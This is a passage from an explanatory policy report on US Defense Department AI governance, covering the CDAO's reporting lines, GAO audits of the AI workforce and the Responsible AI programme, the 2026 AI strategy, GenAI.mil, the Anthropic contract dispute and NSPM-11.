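The DoD Office of Inspector General separately audited the Defense Digital Service, which the CDAO had absorbed. The auditors wanted the CDAO to check whether the department had approved the software and cloud services the team had used since 2015, and whether the department still owned the data in them. They also asked for a formal, documented process for requesting waivers from department rules. The Inspector General's public listing shows all 15 parts of the recommendations as open.

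### A workforce nobody could count

In December 2023 GAO reported that the department could not identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department had described AI work roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not assigned anyone to enter those roles in its personnel databases, develop qualifications for them or update its guidance, and it had no timetable for these tasks. Without these steps, it could not reliably forecast how many AI specialists it would need.

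GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timetable. It also recommended that the personnel under secretary bring the department's staffing plan into line with its strategy. The department partly agreed with all three recommendations. According to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*, the department wanted the first two to name the personnel under secretary as a coordinating office, and it argued that GAO had confused work roles with occupations. GAO rejected both points, replying that the CDAO could already coordinate with the under secretary and that the department had not explained what the confusion was.

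In August 2024 the department accepted the first recommendation in full and sent GAO a plan to label the AI roles in its databases by September 2026 and assign the remaining responsibilities by March 2027. It said it needed more money to finish. GAO had heard nothing further as of its latest public update, in September 2025. GAO listed the two recommendations for the CDAO as open and the third as partly addressed, because the staffing plan had improved but the department's plans still used inconsistent terms for AI staff.

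In the FY2025 NDAA, which became law in December 2024, Congress ordered the Secretary to appoint a civilian official by 30 April 2025 to define and identify the AI workforce. The official's title is Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer, and the appointment expires in September 2030, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221*. The duties closely follow GAO's recommendations. A month earlier, Hicks had used the new charter to make the CDAO the department's coordinator for its AI workforce. Congress did not require the new officer to work for the CDAO, so it added a second responsible official to work that had stalled partly because responsibility for it was unclear.

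### What the direct line was worth

The CDAO's rank helped it most when it sought a role in work that other offices led. Under the 2022 memo, the policy under secretary led the department's dealings with other agencies and the CDAO gave technical support. Yet when President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, the CDAO led the department's response jointly with the policy office, as Turner told DefenseScoop (2024). Turner attributed this to the memorandum's subject, so rank was not the only reason. Still, the early JAIC, several layers down under the Chief Information Officer, seems unlikely to have been given an equal role. Hicks's support also mattered when the comptroller gave up Advana and when she brought Martell into the effort to link the services' networks.

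The office's access to Deputy Secretary Hicks helped it much less in a dispute with an official of similar standing, such as the Chief Information Officer, who could go to her as well. She could have ended the argument over "digital infrastructure" with a one-page memo, but the two offices were still disagreeing about it two years after she introduced the phrase. She also signed the charter 29 months after her own deadline. Hicks had the whole department to run, so an office that depended on her attention had to wait for it.

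The office's leadership also kept changing. Martell left in March 2024 and his successor, Radha Plumb, left in January 2025. Douglas Matty did not arrive until April. The CDAO's direct line to the Deputy Secretary depended partly on the working relationship between the two officials, and each new chief had to rebuild it.

Nobody has compared the office's results under different reporting lines, and a before-and-after comparison is difficult because the JAIC probably also reported directly to the Deputy Secretary in its last year. The direct line probably got the CDAO into more meetings and brought it some useful assets, but did not give it much power over the other participants. After the office moved under the research chief in August 2025, its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now "move much more quickly".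 Mapes had little room to criticise his superiors' decision, but the office had not moved especially quickly under the Deputy Secretary.

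## The Responsible AI programme and its working council

The CDAO also inherited the Responsible AI programme from the JAIC. Through it, the department tries to make its AI systems lawful, safe and trustworthy. According to AI.mil's *DoD RAI S&I Pathway Maps to Trusted AI Ecosystem* (2022), the department traces the programme to two instructions from 2018. The National Defense Strategy called for lawful and ethical use of AI, and Congress, in section 238, ordered the development of ethical and legal policies for the technology.

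### From principles to tasks

The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020. They apply to all of the department's AI, from autonomous weapons to office software. Deputy Secretary Hicks restated them on 26 May 2021 in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021):

- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
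- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how developers made it, and outsiders to the project can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
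- Governable: engineers design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

A Navy programme manager could agree with every word of this and still not know what to do next. Hicks therefore added six "foundational tenets", which are areas of work:

| Tenet | What Hicks asked for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Structures for oversight and accountability, both in each part of the department and across it |
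| Warfighter trust | Training, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and policies for managing risk from design through purchase and use |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in all applicable requirements, the documents that define what a new system must do |
| Ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, companies, universities and other agencies |
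| Workforce | Enough trained people to do all this |

The Department of Defense turned the tenets into tasks in June 2022 with its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, usually called the Pathway. It lists 64 "lines of effort", grouped by tenet, and assigns each to a particular organisation. Hicks had wanted the final version within 150 days of her memo, but it came about eight months late.

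The "responsible" principle, for example, holds people accountable for the AI they use. The governance tenet applies this by requiring an accountability structure in every component, the department's word for a service, agency, command or headquarters office. One line of effort then requires components to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead. The Navy is responsible for its own lead, so it has to find the person and pay the salary.

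CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first lines of effort to be finished. It was probably also one of the easiest, because a component could complete it by giving an existing employee another title. Whether this makes anyone more accountable depends on how much say that employee has over the component's AI projects.

### Who does the work, and who can enforce it

CDAO officials call this arrangement federated. The CDAO writes guidance and policy and provides services such as training. The components use their own staff and money to carry out the tasks assigned to them in the Pathway.

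Dividing the work this way makes sense because a headquarters office can't know what counts as a dangerous error in each of the department's uses of AI. The department had reported 378 uses by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher. The Army's own engineers are much more likely to know when their target recognition software fails. The drawback is that the Army then largely judges its own work. Under the 2023 adoption strategy, components also assess their own "maturity" in data and AI, and that assessment helps determine how they carry out the strategy.

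Three parts of the CDAO share the central role. The Responsible AI Division, a very small office, had to both promote AI and check it. Its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and by streamlining rules that impeded adoption. The Policy Branch plans to write or adjust AI policy, and compares particular uses of AI with existing rules to find gaps and safety problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from components and share them.

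The Responsible AI Working Council connects the CDAO with the components. Hicks created it in the May 2021 memo and told each member organisation to send a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of similar rank. The members came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and 13 headquarters offices, including those of the general counsel, the comptroller and the department's chief of operational testing. Special Operations Command was the only combatant command on the list, though the JAIC could approve others.

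The council's first job was to write the Pathway. It also had to plan how the department would find and train Responsible AI experts, and recommend changes to how it buys AI. An Air Force colonel on the council can warn the other services about a bad dataset or share a useful test, but usually can't commit the Air Force to paying for anything.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the design. The principles and tenets are official instructions signed by a Secretary and a Deputy Secretary, and components are supposed to follow them. But Hicks set no penalty for ignoring them and did not give the council or the JAIC the power to stop a system that violated a principle. The CDAO has since gained wide authority over AI policy, but it still has to go through the Secretary of the Army to assign work to Army officials. Apart from the separate rules for weapons and operational testing, a component's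 own leaders decide whether to delay a project over Responsible AI. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary could overrule them if the dispute reached that level.

### The council that stopped meeting

A Senate report on the FY2025 defence bill called for GAO to review how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. GAO worked on the audit from September 2024 and published it on 14 October 2026.

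The council stopped meeting in late 2024, soon after the audit began, and resumed in August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division had other priorities, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The division was writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to government-wide resources on managing AI risk. The CDAO also changed chiefs during those months. Still, an occasional meeting takes little staff time, and the council's members could usefully have discussed the guidance on generative AI.

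Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out what other components did, so it may have spent time designing procedures that another service already had. These are the officials' own accounts, and they don't show how much time or money the components lost because of the lapse.

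When GAO published its report, the council still had no charter, and no other document set out its members' responsibilities or how often they should meet. GAO therefore warned that the council "is at risk of lapsing again". Hicks had seen a similar need in 2021, when she told the council to propose its own future role in the Pathway. A charter would give a component grounds to complain when the CDAO cancelled a meeting, though it would not force busy people to attend.

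### Three people and 29 unfinished tasks

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for Responsible AI at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest or add staff during the restructuring that followed the office's move under the research chief. With 378 reported uses of AI, that is one person for every 126 uses. This ratio exaggerates their workload, because the components are supposed to do most of the work, but it suggests that the CDAO can't check much of what the components do. GAO also found that the shortage had kept the CDAO from taking further steps on Responsible AI.

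In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, CDAO records showed that 29 of its 64 lines of effort, about 45%, were incomplete. This figure is a rough measure of progress because naming a Responsible AI lead counts for as much as a task that takes years. If components did the easy tasks first, as would be natural, more than half of the work may remain.

### GAO's survey of ten components

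GAO also surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost entirely while the council was not meeting.

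The main results appear in Bot Mutiny's account and in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All 10 had taken at least one step to apply it |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
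| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 reported none for their system |

Components had made more progress on creating committees than on changing the requirements for their systems. Contractors build to those requirements, so if the Army wants a system to warn its operator when its confidence in an output is low, the surest way to get that feature is to require it before the contractor starts work. Hicks asked for Responsible AI only in "applicable" requirements, so some of the four components may have had a good reason to leave it out. The three that didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs have less of an excuse, since her memo specifically called for real-time monitoring.

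The answer on operational risks is hard to interpret. A component that had identified no risks might have looked carefully and found none, or it might not have looked. A careful search seems unlikely to find no risks in most military uses of AI.

Some components also described obstacles they could not easily remove themselves. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most sensitive work takes place. The Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. This makes the "traceable" principle very hard to follow, because the Air Force can't audit data it can't see. A service could demand better documentation in its contracts, but it has less leverage over a large AI company than the whole department does.

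GAO cautioned that its results don't generalise to the rest of the department. One system can't represent all of the Army's AI or the components GAO did not survey, and the ten systems make up less than 3% of the reported total. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, finding four with no matching requirements would mean that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO also relied on what the components reported about themselves. The survey does show that an AI project could still have no Responsible AI requirements four years after Hicks's memo, but not how often this happens.

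### What GAO recommended

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter defining the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. Both remained open in late October, and GAO had set no completion date.

The charter should be simple to produce because it concerns one working group and would need much less coordination across the department than the CDAO's own charter did. Staffing is harder. The department has agreed to address the shortage, but its officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. It could meet the recommendation another way, such as by borrowing people from the services, though people on loan tend to leave around the time they have learned the job.

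GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI roles and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The department had already accepted the recommendation on roles, so getting it to accept again would not have achieved much.

### The 2026 redefinition

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). It covers Responsible AI in one paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

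In it, Hegseth barred AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He told the department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a company's list of what customers may not do with its model. He gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion for buying models, and the acquisition under secretary 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. He also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

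This changed what the term covers. The 2020 principles mostly govern the department's own conduct, such as how it tests a system and who answers for its use, whereas Hegseth's paragraph governs what a company's model will say and what uses the company allows. The paragraph doesn't require testing, so an untested program for spotting tanks could satisfy all of it, because the program has no ideology and may come with no usage policy. A chatbot could fail, however thoroughly it was tested, if its maker forbids one lawful use.

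Part of this is defensible. Elected governments and their laws arguably should decide what the armed forces may do, and a commander has good reason to worry about a model that refuses a lawful task in the middle of an operation. But these points concern who sets the limits on using AI, and they do not reduce the need to find out whether it works.

Objectivity may be hard to measure. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that the military needs factually accurate answers, but asked what objectivity would mean for a model used to assess an adversary's intentions or recommend targets. Analysts with the same evidence often disagree about whether a rival government is bluffing, so a benchmark can't easily check a model's answer to that question the way it can check an answer about a missile's range.

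Hegseth's strategy did not cancel the five principles. In October 2026, GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that puts them into practice, and said the strategy had "clarified" the term. The CDAO therefore has to reconcile two meanings of the term. The "equitable" principle will probably cause the most trouble. In a speech in Texas on 12 January, Hegseth declared, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Techdatorom's *Hegseth Vows to Purge Woke Influences from Military AI Development* (2026). Yet the principle is about minimising unintended bias, including ordinary technical faults. A vehicle detector trained mostly on desert images may do badly in snow, and a commander in Alaska would want that fixed. The CDAO could continue to minimise such bias without using the word "equitable".

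Hegseth dealt with Responsible AI separately from the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate, so Defense One (2026) overstates what he wrote by counting it among them. But the areas where he wanted blockers removed include "test and evaluation and certification", and testing is central to the warfighter trust tenet. He also gave a new board under the research chief the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The principles, the tenets and the Pathway all come from the department's own documents, so the board could presumably waive them for a particular project.

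### Does trust make adoption faster?

The department's original case for Responsible AI was partly about speed. According to the Pathway's foreword, the programme "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy - and enables us to move faster". An intelligence analyst who doesn't know how often a tool is wrong will tend to check everything by hand, so the tool saves no time. If she knows the tool is reliable on ships but poor on trucks, she can rely on it for ships straight away. The foreword also argued that attention to ethics would help keep the trust of allies, whose forces may have to work with American systems.

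Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument after GAO's audit. He told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits.

Hegseth does not seem to accept that speed and safety fit together so well. He wrote in the strategy that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means getting a system to do what people intend. His argument assumes a trade-off between speed and safety, whereas the Pathway argued that safeguards would speed up adoption.

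Each view is probably right about a different stage. Testing delays the first delivery of a tool, sometimes by months, and in a war people could die because of the delay. The benefits of trust come later, when soldiers decide whether to keep using the tool. The department could measure this by comparing how long units keep using tools that have published error rates with how long they keep using tools that don't.

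Hegseth told the CDAO to track how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on those figures. Low usage should reveal a tool that soldiers distrust, but usage figures are much less likely to reveal one they trust too much, because its usage will look excellent until something goes wrong.

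## The move under the research chief and the 2026 push for speed

The CDAO stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary almost five months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy. On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo giving the research chief, Emil Michael, "authority, direction, and control" over the office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*.

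### What the August memo changed

Feinberg listed four aims. One official would run AI strategy, development and use. Researchers and engineers would work more closely with the people deploying AI. The department's main AI platforms would get a clear long-term owner and funding. Management would become simpler, but the CDAO would keep the duties Congress had given it.

He also gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, two data-sharing systems that the CDAO ran. Michael had about as long to propose changes to the CDAO's charter. The strategy came out 88 days late, and the revised charter was still in draft a year after the memo.

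The CDAO still heads the Governing Council and keeps its legal authority over the department's data. Congress also continued to assign work to the CDAO by name, and four months after the move it put the CDAO in charge of the team that must assess the department's AI models. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could require a particular reporting line for the office, which suggests its analysts thought existing law left the choice to Feinberg.

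The extra layer matters most in a dispute. A CDAO who disagreed with the Chief Information Officer could previously take the argument to the Deputy Secretary, but now Michael has to agree that it is worth raising. The CDAO also leads policy on AI assurance, so a CDAO who wanted to delay an unreliable model would first have to persuade Michael, whose job is to get new technology into use quickly.

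But the move did end the awkward split between developmental and operational prototypes. Michael now oversees both and can settle any dispute himself.

### Was it a demotion?

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said that when the department moves an office out from under its top leaders, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority". He added that Feinberg had not explained what would happen to the CDAO's links with the combatant commands, which test and use its tools. Michael Horowitz, a former defence policy official, told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025) that the move could work if the services were already adopting AI without much pushing from headquarters, but he doubted that they were.

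The department argued that joining research to deployment would take AI "from laboratory to battlefield" faster. A defence official also told Breaking Defense that the move would add no "review layers". That may be true of formal approvals, but the move put one more official between the CDAO and the Deputy Secretary. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, later told Federal News Network that the move meant the office no longer needed its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering tools.

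Shanahan was probably wrong about AI, because Hegseth has since made it one of his main priorities and the armed forces can hardly think that it doesn't matter. But he was probably right about the office, because Michael is now the senior official in charge of AI and the CDAO mostly carries out his plans. It is hard to tell how much the move itself weakened the office, since many of its leaders and technical staff had left in the months before.

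The Defense Innovation Unit is a useful comparison because Congress guaranteed its director a direct line to the Secretary after the unit's earlier period under the research chief. In January 2026, Hegseth still put the unit under Michael's supervision through the Department of War memo *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). Because of the law, Hegseth had to limit that supervision to administration, resources and integration, and preserve the director's relationship with the Secretary.

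The unit's director can therefore still go to Hegseth, while the head of the CDAO has no such guarantee. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Michael oversees the unit's budget and a director who bypasses him could face consequences later.

### Direct lines for drones

Feinberg and Hegseth still use direct reporting lines. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* created a manager for drones and other unmanned systems who reports directly to the Deputy Secretary. The manager can give orders about several categories of these systems, but not about existing major programmes. The research chief's office provides only administrative support.

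On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new combatant command under a four-star officer. It would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and have some of the powers of the services, which normally train and equip forces. Owen West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the planning team, Project Agincourt, and reports directly to Hegseth.

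The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule dated 30 November. The team is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, the department is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. West and his deputy wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so he could presumably start a more limited version on his own.

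These appointments weaken the argument that an office moves faster under the research chief. When the department's leaders wanted drones quickly, they chose the kind of reporting line they had just taken from the CDAO. A reasonable explanation is that a drone manager has to overrule the services about expensive hardware, while a service can use the CDAO's software and keep its own programmes. But the CDAO has often needed to overrule the services too, particularly about data.

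### Who decides under the January strategy

Hegseth signed both his AI strategy and the memo on innovation on 9 January 2026. In the memo, he made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and put him in charge of six organisations, including the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and DARPA, the department's advanced research agency. Michael must review each of them every year.

Hegseth also complained that "councils proliferate while accountability diffuses". He abolished two groups on defence innovation and a council of technology officials, and replaced them with a CTO Action Group, which helps Michael, its chair, make decisions. Hegseth did not abolish the CDAO's Governing Council, and could not have done so by memo because Congress had written it into law.

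The AI strategy, published by the Department of War, distributes authority as follows:

| Question | Who handles it |
|---|---|
| May a cleared user with a valid purpose have a component's data? | The CDAO, which can order the release |
| Was a component right to refuse the CDAO's request for data? | The research chief, who can pass the dispute to the Deputy Secretary |
| Can a project skip an internal rule? | A monthly Barrier Removal Board, which the research chief sets up |
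| Are the main AI projects on schedule? | The Deputy Secretary and the research chief, through monthly reports |
| Should an exercise that makes little use of AI lose money? | The director of the office that analyses programme costs, who reviews its funding |
| Are the services working AI into how they fight? | A Joint Staff official, who reports to Hegseth every quarter |

The data rules are the CDAO's clearest gain, since it had mostly relied on persuasion before. If the CDAO asks for the Navy's engine maintenance records and the Navy refuses, the Navy now has seven days to justify its refusal to Michael. The Navy can no longer block a request by ignoring it, but if it keeps refusing, the CDAO still can't overrule it on its own. The rules also gave every component 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data and how to get access to it.

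The move under Michael may have helped the CDAO in this kind of dispute, because he outranks it, wants it to succeed and has an explicit duty to resolve the matter. The arrangement is much less useful for oversight, because the strategy gives the Barrier Removal Board a way to waive safeguards but has no equivalent procedure for an official who thinks a project should slow down.

### Seven projects and a bet on speed

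The strategy's main work consists of seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, including strikes.
- Ender's Foundry builds faster simulations of combat against opponents that use AI.
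- Open Arsenal tries to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence, with the aim of replacing fixed deployments with pressure whose results commanders can interpret.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots.
- Enterprise Agents produces a standard method for building and deploying AI agents for office work.

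Each project had six months to give its users a demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to choose at least three projects to speed up in the same way, and the CDAO ranks these by speed and impact. The CDAO reports on its website that Swarm Forge, working with Special Operations Command, took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. It also reports starting Agent Network with Indo-Pacific Command, which is to get its first targeting agents within a year. The office gives no error rates or test results for either project.

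Hegseth also told the CDAO to have new AI models in use at the department within 30 days of their public release. He made meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models, so a supplier that needs two months to check its model for military use is at a disadvantage.

Hegseth justifies all this by claiming that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The claim has some merit. Waiting does harm that nobody records, such as when an analyst misses a missile launcher because better software is still in review. No AI system is perfectly aligned with its users' intentions, so a department that waited for one would never deploy any.

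Hegseth treats delay as the greater danger for very different systems. If a chatbot fills in a travel form wrongly, someone can correct it the next day, but nobody can undo a strike on a building that a targeting agent picked by mistake. Being months behind a rival also matters much more in cyber defence than in payroll. Hegseth offers no evidence that delay is the greater danger in every case, and officials who accept his claim have less reason to check. Congress was more careful in its 2025 provision on security for AI contractors, which tells the department to weigh both risks. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that Hegseth's strategy already shows which risk the department will judge greater, and they urge Congress to check that it weighs them properly.

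### GenAI.mil and its task force

GenAI.mil is the project most of the department's staff will notice. The department launched the portal in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only major commercial model at first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

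All three can handle sensitive information as long as it is unclassified. ChatGPT's uses include planning, policy, logistics and administration, mostly document-heavy work. The portal does not yet meet the strategy's promise of models "at all classification levels".

The CDAO counts one million users of the portal and nearly 40 million prompts. That is slightly under 40 prompts per person, or about two months of use at one prompt every working day. The number of users has grown quickly for government software, but the low average suggests that many people have only tried the portal. The department has also ordered staff to use it, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. Usage is therefore a poor guide to funding, because an order can raise it without making a tool more useful.

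The CDAO set up a GenAI.mil Task Force, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, to help units get more out of the portal. It sends technical experts to work inside units such as the 82nd Airborne Division and find tasks that AI can speed up. The captains' low rank suits the job of sitting with soldiers and helping them with paperwork, but they lack the authority to settle disputes about safeguards, and doing so isn't part of their mission.

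### A new advisory board and a new name

The department also merged its two main outside advisory boards. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed the five ethical principles, and the much older Defense Science Board wrote technical studies. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board can have up to 40 members and has a budget of about $7 million a year.

The new board can only advise. Under the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, dated 25 February 2026, it works on written tasks from the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the research chief. It sends its advice through the research chief, whose office supports it and who reviews the list of candidates for membership. The board can't choose on its own to study whether the CDAO is deploying AI too quickly. If Michael didn't want that study, Hegseth or Feinberg would have to request it.

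One advantage is that the board's sponsor has the power to act on its recommendations. In Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, a former senior official said the board should examine every aspect of AI, including ethics. Neither of its two permanent subcommittees has AI as its stated subject, though one covers emerging technologies. The charter requires the subcommittees to bring their recommendations to a meeting of the full board, which must be open to the public unless a legal exemption applies. The board closes after two years unless the department renews it.

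In November 2026, the CDAO's office became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office (SIO), according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who already ran the office, stayed in charge. By law, its duties still belong to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

### Who decided in the Anthropic dispute

A dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested these arrangements in early 2026. The CDAO had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

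Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier. The department held that a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. It later argued that, because of Anthropic's criticism in the press, it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models.

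Senior officials made the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Michael negotiated by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from December to March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept, but Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company.

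On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. Three days later the Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

No AI governance body is publicly known to have taken part in the negotiations, including the Governing Council, which Congress told to issue guidance on AI ethics, and the Responsible AI Working Council. The CDAO had awarded the contract, but its superior ran the negotiations.

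Hegseth and Michael had good reason to handle some of this themselves, because whether a company may limit how the armed forces use its product is a political question that colonels on a working council shouldn't settle. But part of the disagreement was technical. The department's testers could have examined whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and their findings would have mattered whoever won the argument about authority. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in a letter why he had not simply ended the contract (Warren, 2026).

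Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on. The department remained free to choose another supplier. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

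On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in force.

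### NSPM-11 and its procurement deadline

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were going on, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on AI. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Defense Department. Its four headings cover adopting AI faster, adapting commercial products, assuring that systems work, and holding commanders accountable for how they use them.

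The memorandum turns part of the department's position against Anthropic into a general rule that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

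The first part of this rule is easy to defend, since no commander wants a supplier to be able to switch off a system during a battle. But it would not have settled the argument with Anthropic, because the company's limits existed only in the contract, and Lin found that it had no technical means of enforcing them. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former intelligence official, notes that the memorandum leaves open who should draw the line on lawful use, and he thinks Congress should. In the same piece, Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, and mainly doubts whether the administration will do what it says on accountability.

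Trump put more weight on safeguards in his memorandum than Hegseth did in January. He required systems to be reliable and controllable, called for rigorous testing, and ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Hegseth must submit standard test methods for national security AI through the director of the National Security Agency. The memorandum does not mention the CDAO, although that office leads the department's policy on AI assurance.

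The procurement deadline fits the January strategy better. Hegseth and the heads of the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. They do not have to publish the result. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how this review would fit with the buying guidelines that Congress had ordered from the CDAO's model assessment team. The team's standard method for assessing models isn't due until June 2027, about eight months after the department's deadline for speeding up its purchases.

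## Autonomous weapons review and independent operational testing

Most of the department's AI bodies can advise or coordinate but can't stop a project. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, lets senior officials block certain weapons, either before full development or later, before troops use them. A separate office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The directive dates from 2012 and the test office from more than four decades ago, so both are older than the JAIC.

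### Which weapons need a senior review

Hicks signed the current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need the operator's approval to fire.

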